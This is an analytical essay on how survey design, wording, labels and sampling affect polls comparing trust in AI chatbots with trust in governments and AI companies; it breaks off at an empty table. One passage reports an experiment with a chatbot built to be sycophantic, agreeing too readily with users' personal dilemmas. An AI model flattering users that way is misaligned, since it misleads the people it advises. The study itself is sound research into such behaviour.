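Pollsters use "trust" and "confidence" more or less interchangeably, and the PERITIA briefing cites 2016 work by the British statistics office that found almost no difference between the two. The answer options and the rest of the question's wording make a larger difference.

American researchers have relied on two questions for decades. The National Election Studies ask how much of the time people can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The General Social Survey (GSS) asks how much confidence they have in the people running a list of institutions. In *The Skeptical American*, Cook and Gronke (2004) put both questions in a national telephone survey in spring 2002 and added their own, which used a scale from 0 to 10. On that scale, 0 meant very strong distrust of the government to do the wrong thing, 5 meant neither trust nor distrust,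 and 10 meant very strong trust in it to do the right thing.

On the standard question, 54% chose one of the two lowest answers, "only some of the time" or "almost never". On the new scale, 23% gave a score below 5, 28% chose exactly 5, and 49% scored above 5, on the trusting side. The same people look mostly disaffected on one question and mostly neutral or trusting on the other. The correlation between the two answers was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that one answer predicts the other perfectly.

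The difference arises at the bottom of the standard scale, which has no way to express distrust. The lowest category therefore combines people who expect the government to harm them with people who want evidence before they believe it. Cook and Gronke call the second group sceptics and think this group is larger than the first. In the CIP ranking, 28% trust elected officials, and a reader can easily assume that the other 72% all think officials are working against them.

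Answers to the standard question also depended more on people's views of current events and leaders, while the new scale captured a more settled attitude. If a pollster uses the standard question to compare trust in politicians with trust in chatbots, the gap may therefore widen after a bad year in politics, even if nobody has changed their mind about chatbots.

### "Best interests", "what is right" and "accurate"

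CIP asked whether people trust chatbots to act in their best interests and whether they trust AI companies to do what is right. The OII asked about accuracy. These are different qualities, so the answers could be very different.

PERITIA's researchers tested this for government and scientists. They asked separate questions about reliance, competence and goodwill, based on philosophers' accounts of trust, and used factor analysis to look for groups of answers that rise and fall together. The answers were so highly correlated that the researchers recommend merging the questions into one scale. The briefing also cites an OECD analysis of 18 institutions in the World Values Survey, in which five underlying factors accounted for 65% of the variation in people's answers. Most people seem to apply their general opinion of an institution whichever quality the pollster asks about.

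This supports CIP's practice of using slightly different wordings, though only for institutions that people have known all their lives. Opinions of chatbots may vary more with the wording. A person can find a chatbot well informed, have no idea whose interests it serves, and refuse to let it book a flight. CIP's finding that people trust chatbots and distrust their makers also suggests this, although the two questions were worded differently. A split-ballot experiment, in which half the sample rates chatbots on "best interests" and half on "what is right", would show how much of that gap comes from the wording.

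The phrase "best interests" may also put politicians at a disadvantage. A chatbot works for its user, but a representative has to weigh one voter's interests against everybody else's, so a voter can think the representative is doing the job well and still answer no.

### Statements to agree with

In some surveys, people agree or disagree with a statement, as in Barna's item about AI and pastors and CIP's item about AI and government decisions. This format risks acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

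Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured the effect of question wording in a national American survey in the 1970s. In one random group, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another, about 57% agreed with the reverse statement. Because the two groups differed only by chance, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both. When a third group had to choose between the two views, only about 46% blamed individuals.

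Acquiescence may also have affected the OII's survey, in which 77% agreed that they feel enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% agreed that they feel worried about the potential risks. At least 47% therefore agreed with both. Enock and Margetts read this as people recognising opportunities and risks together, which is sensible, since the two statements don't contradict each other, but acquiescence would produce the same pattern. On a slider from "more harms than benefits" to "more benefits than harms", which gave respondents no statement to agree with, the average was 57 out of 100, only a mild lean toward benefits.

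If acquiescence inflated CIP's 38% as much as it did the crime item, the true figure would be in the twenties. CIP's later question provides some evidence against this. It offered a choice instead of a statement, so acquiescence can't have produced the answer, and almost 40% chose the AI. The comparison is imperfect because the choice was about fairness.

### Scale points and names

In 1991 the General Social Survey (GSS) asked the same Americans twice about their confidence in similar institutions, using different scales. Interviewers read the first list aloud and offered three answers: "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any". The second list was on paper and offered five, from "complete confidence" to "no confidence at all". The institutions' names also differed somewhat. Tom W. Smith compared the results in *A Comparison of Two Confidence Scales* (1993). The table shows the share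 who chose the top answer on the first list and one of the top two on the second, excluding people with no opinion.

| Name on the three-answer list | Share and rank | Name on the five-answer list | Share and rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court | 38% (1st) | Courts and the legal system | 26% (3rd) |
| Education | 30% (2nd) | Schools and the educational system | 36% (2nd) |
| Executive branch of the federal government | 27% (3rd) | Government departments | 17% (6th) |
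| Organized religion | 25% (4th) | Churches and religious organizations | 39% (1st) |
| Major companies | 21% (5th) | Business and industry | 23% (5th) |
| Congress | 18% (6th) | U.S. Congress | 25% (4th) |

Education and Congress have nearly the same name on both lists, and both score 6 or 7 points higher on the five-answer list. Smith takes this difference as a rough estimate of the effect of the extra answers. Many people who would choose "only some" over "a great deal" will choose the second answer when offered five.

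Smith then attributes the rest of each difference to the names. By this estimate, confidence is about 7 points higher for "churches" than for "organized religion", about 18 points higher for the Supreme Court than for the courts in general, and about 16 points higher for the executive branch than for government departments. Confidence in the executive branch also depended strongly on which party people supported, while confidence in government departments didn't, presumably because people associate the executive branch with the president and government departments with clerks. Smith calls these adjustments speculative, since the scale and the names changed together.

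Answer labels can also be misreported after the survey. AP-NORC's slides report that 49% of Republicans have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies. The press release from AP-NORC (2026) gives 49% as the share with at least a moderate amount of trust. The press release must be right, because only 11% of all adults chose the top two answers. Anyone who copies the slide overstates strong trust several times over.

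### What else is on the list

A rating can depend on what people have just been thinking about. In a 1992 experiment in Germany, Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless had some participants think about a politician who had been involved in a scandal. Those participants then trusted politicians in general less but trusted other, named politicians more, presumably because the named politicians looked better by comparison. In a series of trust questions, a chatbot rated right after an unpopular government could get a higher rating for the same reason.

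Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. Smith's *Can We Have Confidence in Confidence?* tries to explain why two American series on confidence in institutions, one by the pollster Louis Harris and one by NORC, often disagreed in the 1970s. Harris had used seven versions of the question over the years, and the number and order of institutions on its list changed. In several surveys, the confidence items followed a set of gloomy statements, such as that the people running the country "don't really care what happens to you". Smith thought these could well have lowered the scores that followed.

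To limit order effects, AP-NORC shuffles the items for each respondent and reverses the order of the answer options for half of the sample. Shuffling stops one item from always benefiting from its place in the list, but every respondent still rates chatbots alongside the president and the federal agencies.

People's preferences can even reverse depending on whether they rate things together or separately. Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition. People who saw both offered about $27 for the larger one and $19 for the intact one. People who saw only one of them offered about $20 for the larger and $24 for the intact. The number of entries is hard to judge without another dictionary to compare it with, but anyone can see that a cover is torn.

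Accountability may affect trust ratings more when people rate AI and institutions together. Few people rating a chatbot on its own will ask who can remove it if it does badly, but the question comes up more readily when they also rate an official whom voters can dismiss. This is a guess, and the comparison could instead favor the chatbot if the official mainly reminds people of broken promises. An experimenter could test this by having one group rate only chatbots, a second only politicians, and a third both.

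In the 1991 GSS data, ratings of different institutions correlated more strongly within a list than across lists. The average correlation was 0.44 on the five-answer list, where respondents could see all six institutions at once, and 0.27 on the list that the interviewer read out one item at a time. Across lists it was 0.20 to 0.23. Smith at first took the 0.44 as a sign that five answers measure confidence better, but the five-answer ratings were no better at predicting related opinions, and a factor analysis found a separate factor for each list. Some of the agreement between ratings therefore seems to come from sharing a list. A pollster who asks about chatbots and politicians in one battery may therefore find more people who trust both than there really are.

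### Do rankings survive?

Defenders of trust surveys can reply that wording changes how much trust people report but leaves the ranking much the same. Smith comes close to this position, concluding that the differences between the two GSS lists were not especially common, large or inexplicable, and that confidence ratings are not merely "substance-free products of measurement procedures". In his data, most people's ratings of an institution on the two lists matched at least as well as answers usually do when researchers ask the same question twice.

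In the Oxford Internet Institute's results, the level of trust in chatbots varied by 33 points across topics, but their ranking was stable. They always came below experts and online search and above newspapers, television and social media. Rankings did change in the General Social Survey, even though the same people answered both lists within one survey. Religion went from fourth to first and the executive branch from third to last. Only education and business kept their places.

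A change that affects every item about equally, such as adding two steps to the scale, leaves the ranking intact, but one that affects some items more than others, such as renaming the courts, can alter it. Trust in chatbots may be especially sensitive to uneven changes, since many people have only a lukewarm opinion of chatbots and count as trusting or not depending on where the pollster draws the line. This would help explain why trust in chatbots was about 50 points lower in YouGov's poll than in the OII's, while trust in the news was about the same.

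The top and bottom of the trust rankings are more stable than the middle. In both British polls, chatbots ranked above social media and well below the most expert source offered. But in AP-NORC's question about information on the government, more people trusted social media (12%) than chatbots (7%).

In CIP's data, chatbots lead elected officials by 30 points. That is larger than any effect of names or scale points in the GSS data, so a small change in wording wouldn't remove the lead. Asking about information on the government instead of "best interests" might remove it, since Americans put chatbots behind the president on that question. Chatbots' 12-point lead over faith and community leaders is much less secure, because in Smith's data, calling an institution by another name can move its rating by that much or more.

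## What do people have in mind when asked about "AI chatbots" or "the government"?

AP-NORC told respondents which products to think of when it added "such as ChatGPT or Claude" to one of its questions in 2026. Most pollsters ask only about "AI", "AI chatbots", "the government" or "elected officials", and each respondent decides what the term means.

### What "AI" brings to mind

*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from the American public. About 10% of the answers likened AI to a brain, 8% to a robot and 4% to a genie, while others described an assistant, a computer or a growing child. Asking whether AI has your best interests at heart makes much more sense if you picture an assistant than if you picture a computer.

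People's definitions of AI also vary with their age and what they know. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), younger Americans and those who knew little about AI tended to call it "smart" or "intelligent", while older people and those who knew more preferred "artificial" and "fast". People with years of relevant work experience wrote about training, models and programs. Academic questionnaires also vary. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, a review from October 2026, found that some scales ask about AI as a whole and others about particular uses, such as psychotherapy, defence or university admissions.

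A question that asks only about "AI" therefore collects opinions about many things, some of which respondents have barely encountered. A February poll (YouGov, 2026) found that 35% of Americans trust AI at least a fair amount and 58% trust it little or not at all. It also found that 63% had used AI, but only 23% used it regularly.

For many Americans, "AI chatbots" probably means ChatGPT. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 44% had used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini, 17% for Microsoft Copilot and 6% for Claude, as reported by The Next Web (2026). Nearly all Americans recognised ChatGPT's name by August 2025, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker, Wave 3* (2025).

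Even careful labels leave some overlap between categories. In the Oxford Internet Institute's survey, Enock and Margetts asked people to rate "AI chatbots (LLMs)", or large language models, separately from "Google / Other search". Google now shows AI-written answers above its links, so people who encounter AI mainly there could count it as search, which scored at least 10 points higher than chatbots on every topic.

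### Changing only the name

Researchers had described similar decision-making software to participants as an "algorithm", a "computer program", a "robot" or "artificial intelligence", often with no further details, and had disagreed about whether people accept it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) suspected that the choice of term caused part of the disagreement, and in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* they ran the first direct test of how the term affects people's responses.

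In one experiment, 397 people from Prolific, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer" or "automated system", and rated what it refers to. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar people found the thing, 36% in how clearly they could picture it, 18% in how competent it seemed, and between 11% and 14% each in how complex, controllable and humanlike it seemed. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", and as more humanlike than most of the other terms.

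Participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no detectable difference to these answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison with a human may lead people to read every term as "not a human".

The second experiment measured trust among 622 people. Each read a short story in which a human manager or a system with one of six names either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a customer service worker from recorded calls. For work evaluation, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe this as an overall difference, but their regression had interaction terms and used work evaluation as the baseline, so the result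 strictly applies only to that task. The "sophisticated statistical model" got the highest trust of the six system names for evaluating workers and the lowest for assigning work.

In the factory story, people trusted the manager more than "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", an "automated system" or a "sophisticated statistical model", but not detectably more than a "robot" or a "computer program". A researcher could therefore have concluded that people trust humans more than machines, or that they don't, depending on what the machine was called. However, only about 45 people read each version of the story, and with groups that small, a modest gap can be statistically significant for one name and not for another by chance.

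In the two experiments, the machine's name mattered when different groups rated the machine and the human and the researchers compared the averages, but not when each participant compared the two directly. The difference could also arise because the first experiment asked about ability and the second about trust. Still, labels may affect answers less when people choose between a chatbot and an official than when they rate each separately.

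### Labels on a system people can see

Langer and colleagues' participants had little more than a name to go on, but people using a chatbot may not need the name. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, designed to agree with them too readily. Some saw no label, some saw a plain notice that the system was an AI, and others saw warnings about sycophancy.

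The plain notice changed none of the ratings of the chatbot. Every difference from the unlabelled version was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, probably because participants already knew what they were talking to. The warnings about sycophancy made the chatbot seem less objective. The strongest warning, which also mentioned the effects of sycophancy, lowered the perceived quality of the chatbot's answers by only 0.14 standard deviations. No warning changed how understood and cared for people felt.

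*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared humanlike descriptions of AI systems with plainer ones. Some participants learned about a language model and others about a recommender, which suggests things like films or products. On the question where answers changed most, the average fell by 0.75 points after the humanlike description of the recommender and by 0.69 after the plain one. For the language model, it fell by 0.29 and 0.41 respectively. The kind of system therefore affected answers more than the style of the description did.

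Poll respondents fall somewhere between these situations. Daily users have a particular chatbot in mind, and the label will have little effect on their answers, while people who have never used one are much like Langer and colleagues' participants. None of the three experiments used "AI", "AI chatbots" and "ChatGPT" in otherwise identical sets of trust questions, so we can't tell from them how much AP-NORC's added brand names raised its figure.

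### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

A study of Chinese users shows that people who know two chatbots well can trust them differently, and that the difference depends on their opinion of the government. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. All had recently used at least one Chinese AI product, such as DeepSeek, and at least one foreign product, such as ChatGPT. Each person rated both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales, so the comparison is paired.

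Huang and colleagues measured cognitive trust, which is confidence that the system works reliably, and affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond. The affective trust items include willingness to tell the chatbot about one's emotional state. DeepSeek led slightly on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50) and by more on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18). Both leads were larger among respondents who had more trust in the government's handling of AI. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average on that measure.

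| Kind of trust | Trust in government on AI | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

ChatGPT's scores also rise with trust in the government. This could be acquiescence, since respondents answered every item by agreeing or disagreeing with a favourable statement. But acquiescence would raise both chatbots' scores by about the same amount, so it doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek's lead widens.

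The two chatbots differ in more than name. Users in mainland China have to get around restrictions to reach ChatGPT, often through a VPN, and DeepSeek may suit Chinese speakers better. The sample was also young, with many students, and came from an online panel. Even so, the pattern complicates any ranking that treats a chatbot and a government as separate objects. Some of these users' trust in DeepSeek may be trust in the state that regulates it, in which case a pollster who listed both would partly measure the same attitude twice.

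### A chatbot run by the government

The two categories overlap even more when a government runs the chatbot. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, which answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources. Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that Google is its technology partner. The site only gives information for now, and the government plans to add applications and renewals in 2027.

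About a week after the launch, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans how much they would trust "an AI chatbot run by the federal government" to answer questions about government services. The wording is specific about the task and the operator, but someone who answers "not at all" may distrust AI, the agencies that supply the information, or the president, and the answer doesn't show which.

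The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted Donald Trump on subjects such as the 2020 election, which he falsely claims to have won. It then stopped answering certain political questions, and people speculated that the administration had interfered, although the chatbot still contradicted some of his other claims. Respondents who had followed this story could have pictured either a chatbot that checks facts independently or one that the government censors.

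Asking about two AI tools with different operators can separate trust in the operator from trust in the technology. In July 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) asked 1,513 Canadian visitors to the government's website whether they would trust a custom AI application there more or less than the AI features on search engines such as Google and Bing. *Campus AI vs Commercial AI* (2025) asked people identical trust questions about their university's own chatbot and about ChatGPT. Both designs compare one AI tool with another, so a general dislike of AI can't produce a difference in trust. However, the Canadian survey recruited only people who already use the government's website.

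### The tool and its maker

In the Global Dialogues, 55% of people trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) interprets this to mean that trust "doesn't transfer" from the product to its developer. The two questions were worded differently, but PERITIA found that such differences hardly matter for trust in government and scientists. If that also holds for AI, the wording probably doesn't explain a gap of about 21 points.

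People probably judge chatbots and the companies that make them on different evidence. They know a chatbot from their own conversations with it, in which it is usually helpful and polite, but they know the company from news about its lawsuits, lobbying and use of people's data. Someone can reasonably like the product and be suspicious of the company, just as many people like their bank's app but are suspicious of the bank.

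The gap is probably real, but it doesn't show that trust fails to transfer. Given these shares, everyone who trusts AI companies could also trust chatbots, and the two kinds of trust would then be closely linked even though more people trust chatbots. To test for that link, CIP would have to check whether people who trust chatbots are more likely than others to trust the companies. To show transfer, it would have to follow the same people over time.

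Surveys sometimes use matching wording for AI and people but not for companies. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports answers to statements about trusting AI not to discriminate and trusting people not to discriminate, but its statement about companies that use AI is about protecting personal data. The first two answers can be compared directly, but a gap between either of them and the third could reflect who or what is being trusted, what they are being trusted to do, or both.

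Some surveys also ask about company leaders, and most people know little about them beyond what they have seen in the media. In *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, Lahiri (2026) reports for Euronews on a CNBC poll by Generation Lab, which asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine industry leaders to act responsibly. A majority distrusted each leader, ranging from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp.

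Lahiri presents the poll as evidence about the public, but TechSpot reports that all the respondents were aged 18 to 34. Of these, 35% trusted Nadella, 31% OpenAI's Sam Altman, 24% Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 19% Karp. For Nadella and Karp, the shares who trust and distrust add up to 100%, so the pollster either offered no "don't know" option or left those answers out. It is unlikely that every young American has a view on Karp. Many respondents were probably rating "the head of a tech company", and their distrust of an unfamiliar name looks the same in the results as distrust based on his record.

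In November 2026, YouGov asked people to rate the trustworthiness of the leaders of major AI companies as a group (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). With this wording, people don't have to judge names they don't know, but they probably think of the one or two leaders they do know, who may be the most controversial.

### Which government?

"The government" can mean the people in office, the officials who work under them, or the whole system of elections, laws and courts. According to slides from AP-NORC, 72% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies in 2024. By 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the shares were 41% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans. The press release indicates that the 2026 shares include people with only a moderate amount of trust, and the 2024 shares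 probably do too.

Most federal employees work for agencies that outlast any president, so changes this large suggest that many people rate the administration when asked about the agencies. One AP-NORC respondent, a 76-year-old Republican from Idaho, said he tends to trust the federal government, though this can vary with the administration, and that he now has more confidence in it than he has had in years (Fortune, 2026). People can also reasonably trust an agency less because a new president has changed how it works, and the figures can't separate that reason from party loyalty. Independents became more mistrustful of government information under Joe Biden and have not changed their minds under Trump.

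About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents each trusted the federal government's vaccine recommendations only a little or not at all. Here too, people can give the same answer with different things in mind. A Democrat may be thinking of the current health secretary, and a Republican of the pandemic.

Trust is higher for some named agencies. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) asked 1,063 American citizens in February 2026 how trustworthy they considered each agency on a list. The Liberal Patriot's *How Can Government Serve the People When So Few Trust It?* (2026) reports that 57% rated the National Park Service trustworthy and 52% rated NASA so. The weather and ocean agency and the Social Security Administration scored above 40%, and the rest scored lower.

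YouGov's 35% for trust in AI comes from a poll taken in the same week, so a pollster could make AI look far less trusted than the government by choosing the park service for comparison, or place it near the middle by listing every agency. The questions and answer scales differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Like chatbots, the park service benefits from being known mostly through pleasant experiences that people chose to have, and from rarely telling them what to do.

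The same applies to "elected representatives". A respondent may think of the local member who answered their letter, or of politicians arguing on television. Gallup has found for decades that Americans approve of their own member of Congress much more than of Congress as a whole. A survey that asks about "your chatbot" and "elected officials" therefore compares a specific thing respondents know with a general category they mostly dislike.

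### Asking people whom they thought of

Researchers can ask respondents what they had in mind. In a British study published in 2010, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked the standard question about social trust, whether most people can be trusted, and then asked who had come to mind. Many respondents had thought of people they knew personally, although the question is meant to measure trust in strangers, and these respondents were more likely to say that most people can be trusted. Who respondents thought of therefore affected the result, and readers couldn't have known this from the published percentage.

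In 2011, Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey to estimate whom respondents have in mind when asked whether "most people" can be trusted. The survey also asks how far people trust particular groups, including their family, their neighbours, strangers and foreigners. The researchers checked which groups' ratings correlated with the answer about "most people", and called the breadth of that range of groups the radius of trust. In 41 of 51 countries, the answer mainly reflected trust in people outside the respondent's own circle. The radius varied widely between countries, and adjusting for it changed some countries' trust rankings considerably.

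Both methods would work for chatbots and governments. After the chatbot question, pollsters could ask respondents what came to mind, or they could check whether ratings of "AI chatbots" correlate with ratings of ChatGPT, customer service programs or technology companies.

Landesvatter's dissertation, *Methods for the Classification of Data from Open-Ended Questions in Surveys* (University of Mannheim, 2024), explains why pollsters seldom ask respondents what they had in mind and how they could do so with less work. They can ask with a probe, an open question that follows a closed one. A specific probe asks about a term in the question, such as what the respondent understood by "most people", and a category-selection probe asks why the respondent picked a particular answer. Writing an answer takes more effort than ticking a box, and several people usually have to code each answer to keep the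 categories consistent.

Landesvatter's solution is to have people code some of the answers and then adapt an existing language model to classify the rest. She used this method on trust questions to find out whether respondents had thought of people they know or of strangers, and whether their associations were negative. In another study, she asked people to explain their ratings of political trust in recorded speech, to see how much emotion influenced the ratings. A pollster ranking trust in chatbots and politicians who classified answers this way could report separate results for people who had thought of ChatGPT, the president and the civil service.

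### A chosen product and an imposed authority

Even if all respondents pictured the same chatbot and the same government, their relationships with the two would be very different. People choose a chatbot, use it when they like and can switch to another, but they can't leave their government so easily, and it can tax, fine and imprison them.

People who distrust a chatbot can stop using it, which raises the level of trust among its remaining users. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot and half of them trust it. If eight in ten of those who distrust it stop using it, along with one in ten of those who trust it, then 550 users remain and 82% of them trust it, although nobody has changed their mind. If the same 1,000 people are equally divided about their government, trust in it stays at 50%, because those who distrust it are still citizens.

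De Duro and Veltri (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, found that people with no direct experience of language models trust them less than users do. That fits the example, but it would also fit if people come to trust chatbots by using them. A single survey can't distinguish between the two.

People's control over a chatbot may also affect how much they trust it. They decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer, whereas a taxpayer who disagrees with the tax office still has to pay. In Morning Consult's May 2026 report, Laughlin shows that Americans' net trust on AI was positive only for themselves (+16) and for their family and friends, and negative for AI companies and every other organisation on the list. Part of the trust that people express in their own chatbot may therefore be trust in their own ability to use it.

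Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this and still find it useful, because chatbots and governments compete as sources of advice. Someone checking whether they qualify for a benefit can ask ChatGPT or read the official website. If they trust the chatbot more and it is wrong, they may miss a payment or claim one they aren't entitled to. The Proof Strategies poll reported by Government Technology, in which AI searches came 6 points ahead of the US government, compares two sources for the same task. Defenders can also say that the difference in power is part of what people are judging. Citizens may place more trust in a service they can leave than in an authority they can't, and adjusting the results for that would hide a fact about politics.

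This argument supports comparing sources of advice, but it doesn't extend to trust in general. People who say they trust a government to act in their interests mostly mean that it won't abuse its power over them. A chatbot has no such power, so people can't trust it in the same sense. Some distrust of government is also healthy, because elections, courts and a free press rest on the assumption that people in power need watching. A low score for politicians may partly reflect this watchfulness, whereas a low score for a chatbot usually just means that people think it works badly.

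AI companies are more comparable to politicians than chatbots are, since they are organisations whose decisions affect people who never chose them. In the fourth round of the Global Dialogues, trust in AI companies was only 7 points higher than trust in elected officials, while trust in chatbots was 30 points higher. The questions about companies and officials again had different wording, so even the 7-point gap is uncertain.

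## Who answers these surveys, and how far does that tilt the ranking?

The Global Dialogues and the Oxford Internet Institute's British survey relied on volunteers from Prolific. People who join online panels are mostly at ease with computers, and such people are more likely to use chatbots and trust them. A Prolific sample may therefore rank chatbots higher than the general public would.

### Why quotas don't remove the difference

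Pollsters who use volunteers usually point out that their sample matches the population on age, sex and region. They do this with quotas, which fix how many people from each group can take part. A quota can ensure that the right number of women over 60 from the North East take part, but it doesn't affect which of them volunteer.

Suppose 40% of those women use a chatbot every week, and weekly users are three times as likely as the others to belong to the panel. The ratio of weekly users to others is then 40 to 60 in the population but 120 to 60 on the panel, so two-thirds of the women who fill the quota will be weekly users. The sample will still match the census on age, sex and region, so weighting the answers by those characteristics won't correct the imbalance.

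The OII's results may show this skew. Among people who used chatbots equally often, Enock and Margetts found that each extra decade of age raised the odds of trusting chatbots by 12% to 14% on elections, legal matters and health. They report this as a finding about older adults, but older people who join Prolific are probably more unusual for their age than young people who join. According to DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, use of generative AI falls steadily from the mid-forties on, to 8% among people aged 85 or over. Older volunteers who are unusually keen on AI could therefore produce the same pattern.

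### How CIP finds a thousand people

*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study Prolific published to advertise its service, describes how the company puts together CIP's "stratified representative sample". Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region a share of places equal to its share of the world's population, so if 8.5% of the world lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the participants should come from there.

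Prolific also sets quotas for sex and country in regions where it has many members. In regions where it has few, anyone there can take a place, first come, first served. Prolific's staff watch the numbers as they come in, reopen the study to groups that are behind, message people directly, and offer leftover places elsewhere.

Filling places first come, first served favours people who check the site most often and live in the countries where Prolific has the most members. A regional quota could be met even if most of its places went to people in the capital of the region's richest country. Participants also need a good enough connection for a live online discussion, half an hour to spare, and to know one of seven languages. Regional quotas can't bring in the people who don't use the internet, who make up around a quarter of the world's population.

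Banks says that about half of the participants in the early rounds used AI daily by choice. Enock and Margetts cite Microsoft's estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026. That estimate includes occasional users, so CIP's participants are far from typical in their AI use, the trait that matters most for a question about chatbots.

### CIP's own measure of its samples

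CIP has examined the problem more openly than most pollsters. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) propose a score for how closely a sample resembles the world's population and apply it to seven rounds of the Global Dialogues, which did not score highly. They work for CIP and for Remesh, the company whose platform hosts the discussions, so they were evaluating their own organizations' work.

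To calculate the index, they divide the world's population into groups, such as women aged 26 to 35 in Nigeria. For each group i, they compare its share of the sample, pᵢ, with its share of the population, qᵢ:

index = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A score of 1 means that the sample and the population match exactly, and 0 means that they have no group in common. If 80% of people live in one region and 20% in another, a sample split evenly between the regions is off by 30 points in each. The index is 1 minus half the sum of these gaps, or 0.70. To match the population, 30% of the participants would have to be replaced with people from the more populous region.

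| What the groups combine | Global Dialogues, average score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural residence | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The last score is better than it sounds, because even an ideal sample of a thousand people would score only about 0.79. The UN figures divide the world into 2,699 groups by country, gender and age, and a thousand people can't fill them all. Hadfield and Konya also scored the World Values Survey, which interviews random samples of tens of thousands of people. It averaged 0.20 because it covers fewer countries.

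The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) even presents this on its website under the heading that deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling. The heading reverses the two surveys, since the World Values Survey draws people at random and CIP's Global Dialogues rely on volunteers. The same page shows the World Values Survey ahead on age (0.83 to 0.71) and on urban or rural residence (0.85 to 0.63). With only two kinds of residence, a score of 0.63 means the rural share is off by 37 points. The UN put the world's rural population at about 45% in 2018, so only around 8% of CIP's participants can have lived in the countryside. Age and rural life probably have more to do with chatbot use than many of the differences between neighbouring countries.

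Weighting can correct such imbalances, but it makes the results less precise. If few rural people take part, each one has to count for several, and the result then depends heavily on a handful of answers. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. Hadfield and Konya report an average effective sample size of 189 after weighting by country, gender and age in rounds of about 1,075 people, and 233 for the fourth round, the source of the 58% figure.

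These numbers may be too pessimistic. Hadfield and Konya say that weighting loses about two-thirds of the data, which would leave about a third, but 189 is only 18% of 1,075. The rest of the loss comes from a term in their formula that removes participants whose group has no match in the population figures. To account for this loss, the term must remove between 43% and 53% of participants in every round. Nearly every country has men and women of all ages, so a mismatch this large probably comes from differences in how the survey and the UN label age bands or countries. If so, the sample resembles the world more closely than 0.34 suggests, and the effective size is nearer 350.

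Even 233 people would be enough to support CIP's main result, because chatbots' 30-point lead in trust over elected officials would have a margin of error between 6 and 11 points. Their 12-point lead over faith and community leaders might be chance, because its margin of error in a single round could be as large as 13 points.

The index leaves out education, income, internet access and use of AI. Hadfield and Konya say that a sample with a high score can still give biased results if the people who take part differ from the rest of their group. For example, CIP could get a perfect score with the right number of young Nigerian women, even if all of them used ChatGPT daily.

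### How unusual is the OII's sample?

Of the 2,002 participants in the OII's British survey, 92.7% had used a chatbot and 58.9% had a university degree. In the 2021 census, about a third of people aged 16 or over in England and Wales had a qualification at that level or a little below it. Prolific balanced the sample on age, gender and region, but not on education.

Verian, a research company, polled 1,427 adults in Great Britain in the same month. Its panel is open only to people living at addresses it has drawn from the Royal Mail's list, and it weighted the answers by education and past vote as well as by age, gender and region. According to Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026), 69% were using AI tools for at least one purpose.

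DSIT wrote to 83,694 randomly selected addresses between November 2025 and March 2026 and received 30,698 usable responses from people aged 16 or over. It also sent paper questionnaires to many households, including those where it expected everyone to be 65 or older, to reach people who don't go online. For *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey for the BBC, Ipsos questioned 2,000 people aged 16 to 75 online in April and May 2025, and 58% had used generative AI. Ipsos doesn't describe them as a random sample.

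| Survey | Fieldwork | Recruitment | Any use | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
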